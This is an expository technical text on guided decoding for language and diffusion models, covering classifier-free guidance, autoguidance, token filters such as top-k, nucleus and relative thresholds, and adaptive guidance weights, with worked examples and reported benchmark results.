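Each extra unit of the guidance scale γ multiplies a token's weight by the ratio of its probability with the prompt to its probability without it. If token A has probabilities of 0.6 with the prompt and 0.5 without it, and token B has 0.02 and 0.0001, the ratio is 1.2 for A and 200 for B.

| γ | Weight of A | Weight of B | More likely token |
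|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.02 | A, 30 times |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.28 | A, 2.3 times |
| 2 | 0.72 | 4 | B, 5.6 times |
| 3 | 0.86 | 800 | B, 926 times |

The two tokens are equally likely at γ ≈ 1.66. Below that scale guidance looks harmless, because A still wins most of the time.

No probability can exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 / p(token | no prompt), and only tokens that are rare without the prompt can gain much. A token with a probability of 0.5 without the prompt can at most double per unit of γ, whereas B could in principle gain a factor of 10,000.

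Guidance favours tokens that the prompt makes much more likely, which is often what the user wants. If the prompt asks for a reply in French, French words are rare without the prompt and common with it, so guidance should favour them. But token B has only a 2% chance even with the prompt. The prompt made B more likely without making it a good choice, and the ratio of the two probabilities does not distinguish B from the French words. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) raises this objection and bans tokens whose prompted probability is far below that of the best candidate.

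Errors in the unprompted prediction affect decoding much as a reward model's errors do. If the model had given B an unprompted probability of 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, B's weight would halve at γ = 2 and fall to a quarter at γ = 3. The same absolute error on A would have almost no effect. Training puts little pressure on a language model to distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from two in 10,000, yet at high scales the choice of token can depend on that difference.

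*Progress by Pieces* also points out that CFG does not generally sample from the reweighted distribution over whole sequences. Like the token-level rule for rewards, CFG chooses each token without accounting for the effect of guidance on later tokens.

### Models that write from left to right

*Less is More* (2025) credits Sanchez and colleagues with bringing CFG to language models in 2023. An image generator must be trained to predict without a prompt, but an ordinary language model needs no extra training because the decoder can leave the prompt out. Sanchez and colleagues compared γ = 1.5 with plain prompting on standard benchmarks without worked examples, and guidance improved scores on most tasks.

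On mathematics questions where the model writes out its reasoning first, accuracy improved at low guidance scales and declined above about 1.5. More of the guided responses ended in an answer that the grading program could read, but the reasoning behind the answer was worse. Code generation was similar, improving up to about 1.5 and declining above that.

In a separate test, people judged how well a chat assistant followed a system prompt, an instruction that sets the style or role of its replies. They preferred guided replies most often at γ = 3, where these won about 75% of comparisons with unguided ones and were still as relevant to the user's question. This higher optimum is consistent with the benchmark results because the second prediction in the chat test kept the user's question and replaced only the system prompt with a default one. The two predictions therefore differed less than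 predictions with and without a whole prompt do, so the ratios between them were probably closer to 1 and the same γ changed the text less. Values of γ are hard to compare between tests whose second predictions leave out different parts of the prompt.

Three years later, few providers of large language models use CFG when generating text, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026). The extra computation and memory it requires may be one reason. The decoder runs the model twice per token and, as *Less is More* explains, has to keep two caches of intermediate results, one for each prediction.

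A fixed scale also works poorly at tokens where the model is already confident. A token that is nearly certain with or without the prompt has a ratio of conditional to unconditional probability close to 1, so it gains almost nothing from guidance, while an unlikely alternative can have a large ratio by chance. *SPREG* (2026) cites evidence that weaker guidance on high-confidence tokens suppresses fewer valid continuations.

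### A diffusion model for paraphrases

Diffusion language models start from noise or blanks and refine all positions of a text over several steps. Some work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a network, so the image version of CFG applies to them directly. Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, trained such a model to paraphrase questions from Quora. During training, he hid the input question 10% of the time so that the model also learned to write without one. At the end of denoising, the decoder replaces each predicted embedding with that of the nearest token.

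Quality, measured by BLEU against a reference paraphrase, improved as γ rose above 1, peaked at 2.5 and then dropped. It collapsed when γ was below 0.75. To measure variety, Buzzard generated five paraphrases of each question and computed self-BLEU, their BLEU against one another. A higher self-BLEU means the paraphrases are more alike. The table includes a variant that moves the predictions to the nearest tokens at every denoising step.

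| Method | BLEU | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.75 | 25.8 | 44.2 |
| No guidance (γ = 1) | 28.9 | 55.4 |
| Nearest token at every step | 34.2 | 78.4 |
| Nearest token at every step, γ = 3 | 34.8 | 88.6 |

In the last row, guidance improved BLEU by 0.6 points but worsened self-BLEU by 10 points. For one input, from a user who had forgotten a Gmail password, three of the five paraphrases at γ = 2.5 were identical, and one of the other two contained the non-word "myil". At γ = 0.5 all five differed, but one was a question about how to lose a "writing password".

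Buzzard attributes part of the decline at high scales to the final denoising steps. By then, the predictions with and without the question are often close to the same token's embedding. The remaining difference is mostly error, which CFG multiplies. In his measurements, predictions at a constant γ of 2.5 stayed far from any real token until the end, while unguided predictions moved close to one. When he reduced the guidance steadily during denoising, the best starting scale rose to 4.

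In this small experiment, the model trained for three hours on short questions. Buzzard gave each output the same length as the reference answer, which he says inflates the scores. This affects the comparison between scales less, because every scale had the same advantage.

### Perplexity and success in masked diffusion

Masked diffusion language models begin with a row of mask symbols and fill them in over several steps. At each step, the network predicts a distribution for every masked position, given the prompt and the tokens already in place. For CFG, the decoder runs the network a second time with mask symbols in place of the prompt. *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (2025) argues that a fixed input for this second prediction can misdirect the guidance, because the model's certainty about each position changes from step to step.

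*Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* describes CFG as promoting diversity by making generic replies that ignore the prompt less likely. This is compatible with Buzzard's result, because replies to different prompts can become more distinct while replies to the same prompt become more alike.

The most detailed measurements come from *Commitment Before Realization* (Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, August 2026), which tested LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The 13 tasks had constraints that a program or classifier can check, such as including given keywords or keeping to a set length. Each task had 200 prompts, and the model wrote 64 tokens in 64 steps. The paper's formula multiplies the difference between the two predictions by a weight and adds the result to the prompted prediction. A weight of 0 therefore keeps the prompt but adds no guidance,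 and the paper's weights of 0 to 4 correspond to γ = 1 to 5.

They measured perplexity on seven of the tasks, using GPT-2 as the reference model. For three of these tasks, the table shows perplexity and then the share of texts that satisfied the constraint.

| γ | Five keywords | Length | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 / 0.32 | 255 / 0.33 | 84 / 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 30 / 0.65 | 121 / 0.88 | 31 / 0.67 |
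| 2 | 36 / 0.66 | 125 / 0.79 | 36 / 0.65 |
| 3 | 50 / 0.62 | 257 / 0.81 | 53 / 0.64 |
| 4 | 77 / 0.60 | 675 / 0.69 | 70 / 0.62 |
| 5 | 110 / 0.60 | 1,364 / 0.57 | 132 / 0.58 |

Perplexity was lowest at γ = 1.5 on all seven tasks, so weak guidance made the text more predictable than no guidance. At γ = 5 it was 3.6 to 11.2 times that minimum. The scale at which guided text first became less fluent than unguided text varied by task, from 2.5 on three of the four keyword tasks to 4.5 on sentiment. Perplexity also falls when text becomes repetitive, so repetition may explain part of the drop at γ = 1.5.

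Success rates on the 13 tasks peaked at scales from 1.5 to 4.5, depending on the task, and all were lower at γ = 5, though for avoiding commas the drop was only from 0.89 to 0.88. On four tasks, success at γ = 5 was no higher than without guidance. For length control, the same scale gave the best success rate and the best perplexity, but on other tasks the two conflicted. For example, including ten keywords worked best at γ = 3, with a success rate of 0.73, but perplexity there was 51, compared with 32 at γ = 1.5.

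These averages combine prompts that respond very differently. Zhou and colleagues generated 24 texts for every prompt at every scale and sorted the prompts by how their success rate changed. About 62% succeeded more often with guidance, and 23% already succeeded without it. For another 9%, strong guidance lowered success by more than ten percentage points with no gain at any other scale, and 4% almost never succeeded. The shares were nearly the same for a second model, Dream. Average success declines at high scales mainly because guidance harms a growing number of prompts, though others can still benefit at the same scale.

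### When guidance can stop

Zhou and colleagues also asked how long the decoder needs guidance. They generated one text per prompt at γ = 3 and chose seven points between 5% and 60% of the way through it. From each point, they completed the text 24 times with guidance and 24 times without. A prompt's switch-off point is the earliest of these points where unguided completions do about as well as guided ones, provided the same holds at every later point.

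Half of the completions were used to choose the switch-off points and the other half to evaluate them, so that a lucky result could not count as evidence for the point it selected. Across the 13 tasks, switching guidance off at each prompt's own point changed the success rate by between −2.4 and +4.2 percentage points. The largest gain was on sentiment, where late guidance did harm. The typical switch-off point came 16% to 42% of the way through generation. On keyword, length and sentiment tasks, 55% to 78% of the positions were still masked then, so whether the text would meet the constraint was in effect settled long before most of the words were chosen.

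Many prompts had no switch-off point. They made up 4% to 49% of the prompts on twelve of the tasks, and all of the prompts on the remaining task, which the model almost always failed. These prompts kept guidance to the end and counted as a difference of zero in the comparison, which makes the average loss look smaller. Among only the prompts that did switch, five of twelve tasks missed the 3-point margin that Zhou and colleagues had set in advance, although all five stayed within 5 points. Using a single switch-off point for every prompt in a task did 9.5 to 13.4 percentage points worse than using individual ones.

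Switching guidance off early also improved fluency. On 11 of the 12 tasks with a measurable switch-off point, average surprisal per token fell by 0.14 to 1.37 nats, equivalent to dividing perplexity by 1.15 to 3.9.

The covariance rule for tilted distributions explains why guidance stops helping. At any step, each possible next token gives some probability that the finished text will meet the constraint. Raising γ changes the average of these probabilities at a rate equal to their covariance with the guidance signal, which is the difference between prompted and unprompted logits. If every likely token gives the same probability of success, the covariance is zero and guidance cannot raise the success rate at any scale, though it can still change which words appear and so damage fluency. If the signal favours tokens that make success less likely, guidance lowers the success rate.

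*Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about timing. Its theoretical analysis of a small exact model finds that strong guidance harms quality early, when most positions are masked, and improves it late. One cause it identifies is that guidance can make the sampler fill in positions too quickly at the start. This could not happen in the census, where LLaDA filled one position per step. The two studies also measure different things, since a text can satisfy a keyword constraint and still be a poor sample from the model's distribution.

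### Tokens that clash

To save time, masked diffusion models often fill in several positions in one step. The network predicts each position separately, so the decoder has no joint probability for the combination and draws each token independently of the others in that step. Guidance makes this riskier because it changes each position's distribution separately.

Suppose two neighbouring positions should hold the name of a city. The network gives "New" 0.9 and "Los" 0.1 at the first position, and "York" 0.9 and "Angeles" 0.1 at the second. If the decoder samples the two tokens independently, they fail to match 18% of the time. If guidance then favours Los Angeles, it might multiply the weight of "Los" by 3 and that of "Angeles" by 20. This raises the probability of "Los" to only 0.25 but that of "Angeles" to 0.69, so the decoder writes "New Angeles" 52% of the time and "Los York" 8% of the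 time. If the decoder had filled the first position and run the network again before filling the second, "Angeles" would have been so improbable after "New" that multiplying its weight by 20 would still have left it unlikely.

Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *FastGuide*, measured this effect in Dream. Their method completes the partly masked text, scores it with a reward model and uses the gradient of the score to adjust the logits at every position. At each step, they took the two positions with the most confident predictions, which a parallel decoder would fill together. They counted the pair as incompatible if placing the first token reduced the second's probability to below about 37% of its earlier value, a drop of one nat in log-probability. Guidance raised the average number of incompatible pairs per prompt from 1.04 to 2.47, and the share of prompts with at least one from 58%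 to 90%.

In one of their examples, the model had to spell out the abbreviation "CPA". Unguided parallel decoding began correctly with "Certified Public", but guided parallel decoding did not. Their remedy fills the positions in a group one at a time and updates the base model's predictions after each, while reusing the same reward adjustment for the whole group. Reusing the adjustment did little harm, but reusing the base model's predictions lowered quality, whether or not the adjustment was updated. The conflicts between tokens therefore arise because the base model's predictions at one position do not yet reflect the token chosen at another, and the outdated reward adjustment matters much less.

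Thaker and colleagues did not test CFG, but CFG also adjusts each position separately, and Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with it. On 905 prompts with a known switch-off point, filling 16 positions per step instead of one lowered success from 0.93 to 0.68 when guidance stayed on throughout. When guidance stopped at the switch-off point and only the later steps filled 16 positions, success fell from 0.82 to 0.76. With one position per step, stopping early seems to lower success by 11 points, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this gap to the way they selected the prompts, which makes the 0.93 too optimistic. Fluency suffered either way, with perplexity rising from 123 to 238 under full guidance and from 85 to 264 when guidance stopped early. Stopping early therefore limited the drop in success but not the rise in perplexity.

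### Guidance away from a weaker model

Autoguidance, in which a weaker version of the model supplies the second prediction, needs no prompt. It exaggerates whatever the strong model has learned that the weak one has not. For models that predict token probabilities it has the same form as CFG:

guided(token) ∝ p_strong(token)^γ × p_weak(token)^(1−γ)

*Flow Map Language Models* (2026) reports that two masked or otherwise discrete diffusion models failed with this rule at scales of 10 and above. Their perplexity exceeded 1,000, or their text collapsed to a small set of words. A model that denoises continuous values stayed stable up to a scale of 100. The paper suggests that the rule's multiplicative form causes the failures, since a large exponent amplifies whatever the pre-trained model already favours. In the two-token example, token B's ratio of 200 becomes a factor of more than 10²⁰ at γ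 = 10.

In *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a weak model that needs less computation. They attached a small network, called a probe, to an early layer of an already trained diffusion language model and trained the probe to predict the clean text from that layer's internal values, keeping the main model frozen. The probe needs about 2% of the main model's computation, whereas ordinary autoguidance runs a second full model. To get the guided prediction, they subtract the probe's prediction from the main model's, multiply the difference by (γ − 1), and add the result to the main model's prediction.

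The tests of probe guidance used text generated without prompts and compared models at equal unigram entropy. At an entropy of 5.40, about that of the web text used for training, guidance lowered perplexity under GPT-2 Large from 38 to 23 on ELF-L, a model that denoises embeddings (a separate table in the same paper gives 36.8 and 23.2). On FLM-B, which works directly on tokens, perplexity fell from 79.3 to 65.2. One probe design that helped ELF raised FLM's perplexity to 85.9, so the result depends on the choice of probe.

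Holding entropy equal rules out the simplest explanation, that guidance lowered perplexity by using a less varied vocabulary. The result supports the census finding that moderate guidance can make text more fluent than the base model's. However, its scope is narrower than the figures suggest, because Dilip and colleagues traced ELF's baseline curve by varying a form of guidance the model already had, so the 38 may include some guidance. Unigram entropy also ignores word order and cannot detect repeated phrases spread over a varied text.

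Unguided samples from ELF-L mention "waste repositorys" and imports at a historic low of "$2 a barrel". A guided passage has smoother sentences and a much lower perplexity under GPT-2, at 25. But it misspells "employees" and makes no sense as an account of tax policy, since it says that "more wealthy low-income families" will face property tax cuts.

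## Limiting the candidate tokens before guidance is applied

Most guided decoders apply guidance only to tokens that are relatively likely under the base model. A filter sets the probability of every other token to zero, so those tokens cannot be selected at any guidance weight.

### Three filters

In a guided step, the filter uses the base model's next-token probabilities, p, to select an allowed set of tokens, V. The decoder then scores and chooses only from V. The common filters differ only in how they define V:

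top-k: V = the k tokens with the highest p

nucleus: V = the smallest set of tokens whose total probability is at least P

relative threshold: V = every token z with p(z) ≥ α × p_max

Here p_max is the probability of the most likely token. The table shows how many tokens each filter keeps for three invented next-token distributions.

| Distribution | Top-k, k = 20 | Nucleus, P = 0.9 | Relative threshold, α = 0.1 |
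|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.95, 50 at 0.001 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 tokens at 0.005 | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| One token at 0.6, 400 at 0.001 | 20 | 301 | 1 |

Top-k keeps the same number of tokens however certain the model is. In the first row it admits 19 very unlikely tokens, and in the second it drops 180 that are as good as the ones it keeps. A nucleus adapts to the model's certainty, but in the third row it has to admit 300 unlikely tokens to reach its probability total. Only the relative threshold limits each token individually, because every allowed token must be at least α times as likely as the most likely one.

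Top-k has a practical advantage because it fixes the number of calls to the scorer. Deng and Raffel estimate that generating each GPT-2 Large token takes 3.4 times as much compute when GPT-2 Small scores 20 candidates. At the same compute per candidate, scoring 50 would raise that to about 7 times.

If the decoder divides the logits by a temperature t before filtering, a relative threshold of α has the same effect as a threshold of α^t on the original probabilities. At t = 0.7, a threshold of 0.1 acts like one of about 0.2.

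### Filter first, then guide

The filter must use the base model's probabilities, not the guided ones. In the restaurant example, "delicious" has a base probability of 0.01, and top-3, a nucleus of 0.9 and a relative threshold of 0.1 would all remove it. If guidance were applied first, λ = 40 would raise "delicious" to 0.73, making it the most likely token, which every filter keeps at any setting. If the filter comes first, "friendly" gets nearly all the probability at λ = 40 and average quality is 0.80. Without a filter, average quality never exceeds about 0.71.

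*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) cuts the base model's distribution to its 0.9 nucleus before adding the guidance signal, then samples from the remaining tokens. The signal is the difference between the logits of two fine-tuned models, one trained on non-toxic comments and the other on toxic ones. On GPT-2 Large, the average worst toxicity among 25 continuations fell from 0.527 to 0.314, while perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4. Human raters found the guided text as fluent as the unguided text. GeDi, the earlier method based on Bayes' rule, reached a toxicity of 0.363 with a perplexity of 60.0, but it also uses a different scorer, so the gap does not measure the benefit of filtering first.

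The same team also steered GPT-3 Ada, OpenAI's smallest GPT-3 model, through a service that returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. Even with this forced top-100 filter, toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293. *SyRuP* (2026), a method for making models follow their system prompts, likewise tries to protect fluency by using its learned reward to rerank only the base model's top-k tokens.

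### What a hard limit adds to the KL penalty

Under a KL penalty, a high enough score can make up for any token's low probability. A token a million times less likely than the most likely token has a log-probability 13.8 nats lower. If the scorer overrates it by 1, the two become equally likely at λ = 13.8. A relative threshold of 0.1 allows only tokens within 2.3 nats of the most likely one, and all other tokens keep a probability of zero however high the weight or the score.

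The filter therefore also excludes the occasional nonsensical token that a limit on the KL divergence of the whole response can miss, as in the earlier example.

Filtering also changes the distribution, even without guidance. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of m, sampling only from them gives a KL divergence of −log m from the unfiltered distribution. For a nucleus of 0.9 this is at most 0.105 nats per token, so it can reach 10.5 nats over 100 tokens, more than the limit that Mudgal and colleagues set for a whole response. This doesn't necessarily make the text worse, since the divergence comes from dropping unlikely tokens. A KL limit chosen for an unfiltered decoder is therefore too strict for a filtered one.

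### Removing the filter

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the relative threshold in a method that depends on it completely. The method compares a large language model with a small one from the same family and picks the allowed token with the highest

log p_large(token) − log p_small(token)

The idea is that small models are more prone to repetition and drifting off topic, so the difference between the two models' log-probabilities favours what the large model does better. In the terms used here, this difference is the score and the guidance weight is infinite. The large model's probability does not separately affect the ranking, so only the filter keeps out implausible tokens.

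Two of their examples show what goes wrong without this limit. In a passage where the right next word was "1961", the large model gave the fragment "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion and the small model gave it 8 in 100 trillion. Both probabilities are negligible, but their log-ratio of 10.6 was the highest of any token. The opposite error occurs with "unicorn", which the tokenizer splits into "unic" and "orn". Both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its log-ratio is only 0.0006, lower than that of many bad continuations. At α = 0.1, "orn" is the only token left, so it is chosen whatever its log-ratio.

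Li and colleagues then removed the filter, using GPT-2 XL as the large model and GPT-2 Small as the small one.

| | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence with prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 17.8 |
| No filter | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 200,000 |

The unfiltered text was gibberish, and its perfect diversity score is another case of jumbled words scoring well on that measure. This is the clearest ablation of a filter, but it is an extreme one because the weight is infinite. At a moderate weight, the base model's log-probability still affects which token is chosen, so removing the filter should do less damage.

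### Alignment-aware decoding

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, apply the same rule to two versions of one model, from before and after preference training with DPO. A token's score is the log-ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. The filter keeps tokens with at least 0.1 times the probability of the trained model's most likely token, and the decoder picks the highest-scoring one.

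They expect the unfiltered rule to produce degenerate text, for reasons similar to those in the "NetMessage" and "unicorn" cases. If training raises the probability of a necessary word from 0.90 to 0.91, the word's score is 0.01. If it raises the probability of a stray token from one in 10 million to one in a million, the token's score is 2.3. Preference datasets are small, so such changes in rare tokens are mostly noise.

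In tests on six preference datasets and four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, alignment-aware decoding had the highest average reward in all 24 combinations. For most of the datasets, a reward model trained on ten times as much data as the guided model did the scoring. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama on the UltraFeedback dataset, alignment-aware decoding scored 2.21, compared with 0.68 for greedy decoding from the trained model and 1.04 for emulated fine-tuning, which puts a finite weight of 4 on the same log-ratio.

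GPT-4 and human raters mostly preferred the method to greedy decoding. GPT-4 preferred it in 73% to 77% of comparisons for the models trained on the Skywork data, but in 44% to 76% for those trained on the Nectar data. Human raters preferred it 58.7% of the time. The human study had 502 judgements spread over four baselines, so if each baseline received about 125, that result is only about two standard errors above an even split.

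The lead also depended on how Berdoz and colleagues trained the models. The 24 combinations used a form of DPO that adjusts only a small set of added weights. When they retrained all the weights, emulated fine-tuning scored higher in 3 of 12 combinations.

Berdoz and colleagues varied the threshold α with the 3-billion-parameter Llama on three datasets, and performance peaked at about 0.1 to 0.2. A peak between the extremes is expected, because α = 0 removes the filter and α = 1 leaves only the most probable token, which is ordinary greedy decoding. More usefully, 0.1 worked for every model and dataset without retuning. Li and colleagues had also used 0.1 throughout, with a different pair of models.

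### Classifier-free guidance with a threshold

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added the relative threshold to CFG, with α = 0.1 and the prompted probabilities as p. Their second prediction leaves out the system prompt or, in one benchmark, only the rules within it. The threshold would remove token B from the earlier two-token example, since B's prompted probability is 30 times lower than A's.

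The table gives the percentage of tests passed by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then by the same model after Mu and colleagues trained it further to follow system prompts. The distractor tests use examples of unrelated work to pull the model off task. The format tests put checkable instructions in the system prompt, and the attack tests are attempts to extract or bypass an access code.

| γ | Distractors | Format | Attacks |
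|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3 / 81.3 | 66.6 / 84.0 | 55.4 / 77.8 |
| 1.5 | 78.2 / 82.1 | 75.5 / 85.1 | 59.8 / 78.8 |
| 2 | 76.8 / 83.9 | 75.1 / 83.4 | 61.0 / 79.2 |

Guidance clearly helped the original model on the first two tests, but its effect on the further-trained model was within the margin of error. Mu and colleagues also varied α and found that the threshold gave modest gains. We can learn little from that sweep about the filter's value, because they ran it on the further-trained model, where guidance barely changed the results and the filter therefore had few bad choices to prevent. The tests also measure compliance, not fluency, and the guidance scales stopped at 2, well below those at which text from LLaDA became incoherent.

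### The filter's own effect

A filter also changes the output without any guidance, and this can make guidance look better than it is. Contrastive decoding is a popular way to reduce how often models mention objects that are not in an image when answering questions about it. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that much of its reported benefit on yes-or-no questions comes from the filter. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "No", a probability of 0.92 and "Yes" 0.08. Ordinary sampling is wrong 8% of the time. A threshold of 0.1 removes "Yes", so the answer is always right, even without contrast. The filter has turned sampling into greedy decoding, which does better on this kind of test.

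*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) measured the shift on longer answers by sampling with the filter alone. As the threshold rose, the answers became steadily more similar to greedy ones. A fair baseline for filtered guidance is therefore the same filter with the guidance weight at zero. The *DExperts* comparison is close to this because the baselines also used nucleus sampling at 0.9.

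### What filters cost and what they miss

A filter can remove the right token. If a prompt asks for French but the base model gives an English word a probability of 0.60 and the best French word 0.05, a threshold of 0.1 excludes the French word, and no guidance scale can recover it. In the "1961" example, the correct token had a probability of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 would have excluded it whenever another token exceeded 0.2. The same problem appeared in Deng and Raffel's sentiment test, where turning negative openings positive more than 53% of the time required 50 candidates instead of 20.

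Filters do not help when the scorer makes mistakes among plausible tokens. Berdoz and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama on different fractions of the Skywork data and compared their method with best-of-2 sampling. With 5% of the data or more, their method's reward was at least 3 points higher. With 1%, its reward was −2.59, against −2.11 for best-of-2, presumably because the log-ratios were too noisy to rank even the allowed tokens.

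Repetition also passes every filter, because the base model assigns the highest probabilities to the tokens in a loop. A stricter threshold can even encourage loops by moving the output towards greedy decoding. In Li and colleagues' tests, greedy text from GPT-2 XL had a diversity score of 0.01 to 0.04, compared with 0.83 to 0.92 for contrastive decoding.

A filter limits how improbable each token can be, but not how improbable the whole text can become. At α = 0.1, every token can be 2.3 nats less probable than the best choice at its position, so the total difference over 100 tokens can reach 230 nats. The threshold can also fall as the text gets worse. If an odd choice flattens the base model's next-token distribution, p_max falls and the threshold falls with it, so the filter admits more tokens.

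Beam search makes this worse by looking for texts with the highest total score. When Berdoz and colleagues tried it with their log-ratio on the Skywork data, reward fell rapidly as they added beams, even at α = 0.7, which allows only tokens nearly as probable as the best one. They trace the problem to predictable tokens, where both versions of the model nearly agree but the small difference between them can override an obvious continuation.

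One remedy switches the score off when the entropy of the pre-training model's probabilities over the allowed tokens is below a set limit. The decoder then treats those probabilities as equal, so the ranking follows the trained model's own probabilities. With this gate, adding beams improved the reward instead of lowering it. The test covered one dataset at a much stricter token threshold than the usual 0.1, so it does not show that the gate alone would be enough at 0.1.

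## Varying the guidance weight during generation

A filter limits which tokens guidance can choose, but the guidance weight can also change from one position to the next. Suppose a review begins "The kitchen took a lot". The base model gives "of" a probability of 0.999 and a stray token 0.001, and the scorer wrongly rates the stray token 1 point higher than "of". A few words later, the base model gives "slow" and "kind" a probability of 0.5 each, and the scorer correctly rates "kind" 0.2 points higher than "slow".

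| λ | Probability of the stray token after "a lot" | Probability of "kind" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 15 | above 0.99 | 0.95 |

At λ = 5, guidance is already too strong after "a lot", where it produces the stray token about one time in eight. It is still weak at the choice between "slow" and "kind", so no single weight suits both positions.

In theory, a constant weight is enough, because no varying weight can achieve a higher reward than the tilted distribution at the same KL divergence. Varying the weight can help in practice because decoders only approximate that distribution, and scores can be wrong and leave out qualities such as fluency. HedgeTune searches for the best single weight, whereas the methods below change the weight or the search width within a response.

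### Strength from entropy

Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, set the strength from two entropies at each step. The decoder takes the k most probable tokens and computes the entropy of the base model's distribution over them. It also asks an attribute classifier how likely the reply is to have the desired property, such as happiness, if each candidate comes next. A softmax turns the classifier's answers into a distribution over the candidates, whose entropy is low when the classifier clearly favours a few of them. Each entropy H then sets an exponent:

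a = 1 + 1 / (1 + H)

guided(token) ∝ p(token)^a_lm × p_c(token)^(λ × a_c)

Here p_c is the classifier's probability. The exponent a_lm is computed from the entropy of the base model, and a_c from the entropy of the classifier. Both exponents lie between 1 and 2, and the more certain distribution gets the larger one. With greedy decoding only the ratio of the exponents matters, so the effective guidance weight is λ × a_c / a_lm, which stays between λ/2 and 2λ.

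That range is narrow. In the opening example, the base model's entropy is 0.008 nats after "a lot" and 0.69 nats at the choice between "slow" and "kind". Ignoring the classifier's exponent, the effective weights are 0.50λ and 0.63λ, respectively. At λ = 15, the stray token would still have a probability of about 0.65.

The main tests used DialoGPT, a dialogue model with 176 million parameters, and 1,286 test examples from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations. The replies had to express one of six emotions or perform one of four dialogue acts, such as asking a question. Shin and colleagues added their rule to Yang and Klein's FUDGE and to two more recent methods, Director and DASC. They tuned λ for each method until a grammar classifier scored the replies about as high as unguided ones. Separate classifiers then judged whether the replies had the right emotion or act.

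| Target and method | Correct with fixed λ (%) | Correct with entropy-based strength (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, FUDGE | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| Emotion, Director | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| Emotion, DASC | 74.7 | 75.7 |
| Dialogue act, FUDGE | 41.1 | 46.4 |
| Dialogue act, Director | 71.0 | 71.6 |
| Dialogue act, DASC | 42.6 | 47.2 |

The grammar scores ranged from 90.2 to 91.2, and those for the two versions of each method differed by less than 0.1. Each accuracy has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.4 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance, but those of 4 to 5 points probably are not.

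Three human raters also compared Director's replies with and without the rule, on 10 contexts for each emotion and dialogue act. On a scale of 1 to 5, the rule raised their score for how sensible the replies were from 2.75 to 3.15 for emotions and from 2.78 to 3.36 for dialogue acts. The grammar classifier's scores barely changed, so the classifier probably misses much of what readers notice.

The advantage was smaller on larger models. In the emotion test with Director, the gain was 0.4 points on the 1.1-billion-parameter DialoGPT and 0.2 on Llama-2 7B, although Llama-2 gained 2.7 points on a different dialogue dataset. Simply prompting Llama-2 to express the emotion gave 76.3% accuracy, compared with 75.7% for guidance with entropy-based strength.

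An ablation tested whether the base model's uncertainty is useful on its own. When Director controlled emotion and dialogue act together, fixed strength gave accuracies of 80.5% for emotion and 60.7% for dialogue act. Using only the base model's entropy lowered these to 79.2% and 58.6% and raised the grammar score by 0.09 points, while using the classifier's entropy raised accuracy to 81.2% and 61.2%. Because a_lm is always above 1, the base-model version guides more weakly at the same λ, which may fully explain its lower accuracy and higher grammar score.

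Entropy is a weak signal of where to intervene because it measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, not how much the choice affects the target. A model may be unsure whether to write "big" or "large", but the choice hardly affects the emotion of a reply. Shin and colleagues report that DialoGPT's entropy is lower at prepositions (3.04) than at nouns (4.81), which supports guiding content words more strongly. But entropy is 5.10 at auxiliary verbs, higher than at nouns, adjectives or main verbs, even though auxiliaries are grammatical words that carry little emotion.

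### Guiding contested tokens

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before producing each token. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, use the prediction after the first pass as a weak model and the final prediction as a strong one:

guided logit = final logit + ω × (final logit − first-pass logit)

This is autoguidance with ω = γ − 1. Their adaptive version reduces ω when one token is clearly ahead:

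ω = ω_max × (1 − (p₁ − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities in the final unguided prediction. The same gate would solve the opening example. With a maximum weight of 15, the effective weight is 0.03 after "a lot", so the stray token stays at 0.001. At the choice between "slow" and "kind", the margin is zero and the full weight raises "kind" to 0.95.

On a multiple-choice question about which natural disaster leaves a narrow path of destruction through a forest, the model Ouro-1.4B scored "earthquake" slightly above "tornado", with average log-likelihoods of −0.201 and −0.209. But the score for "tornado" had risen much more between the first and final passes. Guidance at ω = 0.5 continued that trend and put "tornado" ahead, at −0.170 against −0.199.

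Across four models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, guidance at this strength gained 6.4 to 13.3 percentage points on the 20% of questions where the model was least certain, and at most 0.4 points on the 20% where it was most certain.

The best strength depends on whether the model scores fixed answers or writes its own. Multiple-choice accuracy was highest near ω = 0.5, but generation worked best at 0.2 to 0.3. At ω = 0.8, Ouro-1.4B lost 8 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 10 on HumanEval, a programming test. At ω = 1, the losses were 20 and 22 points.

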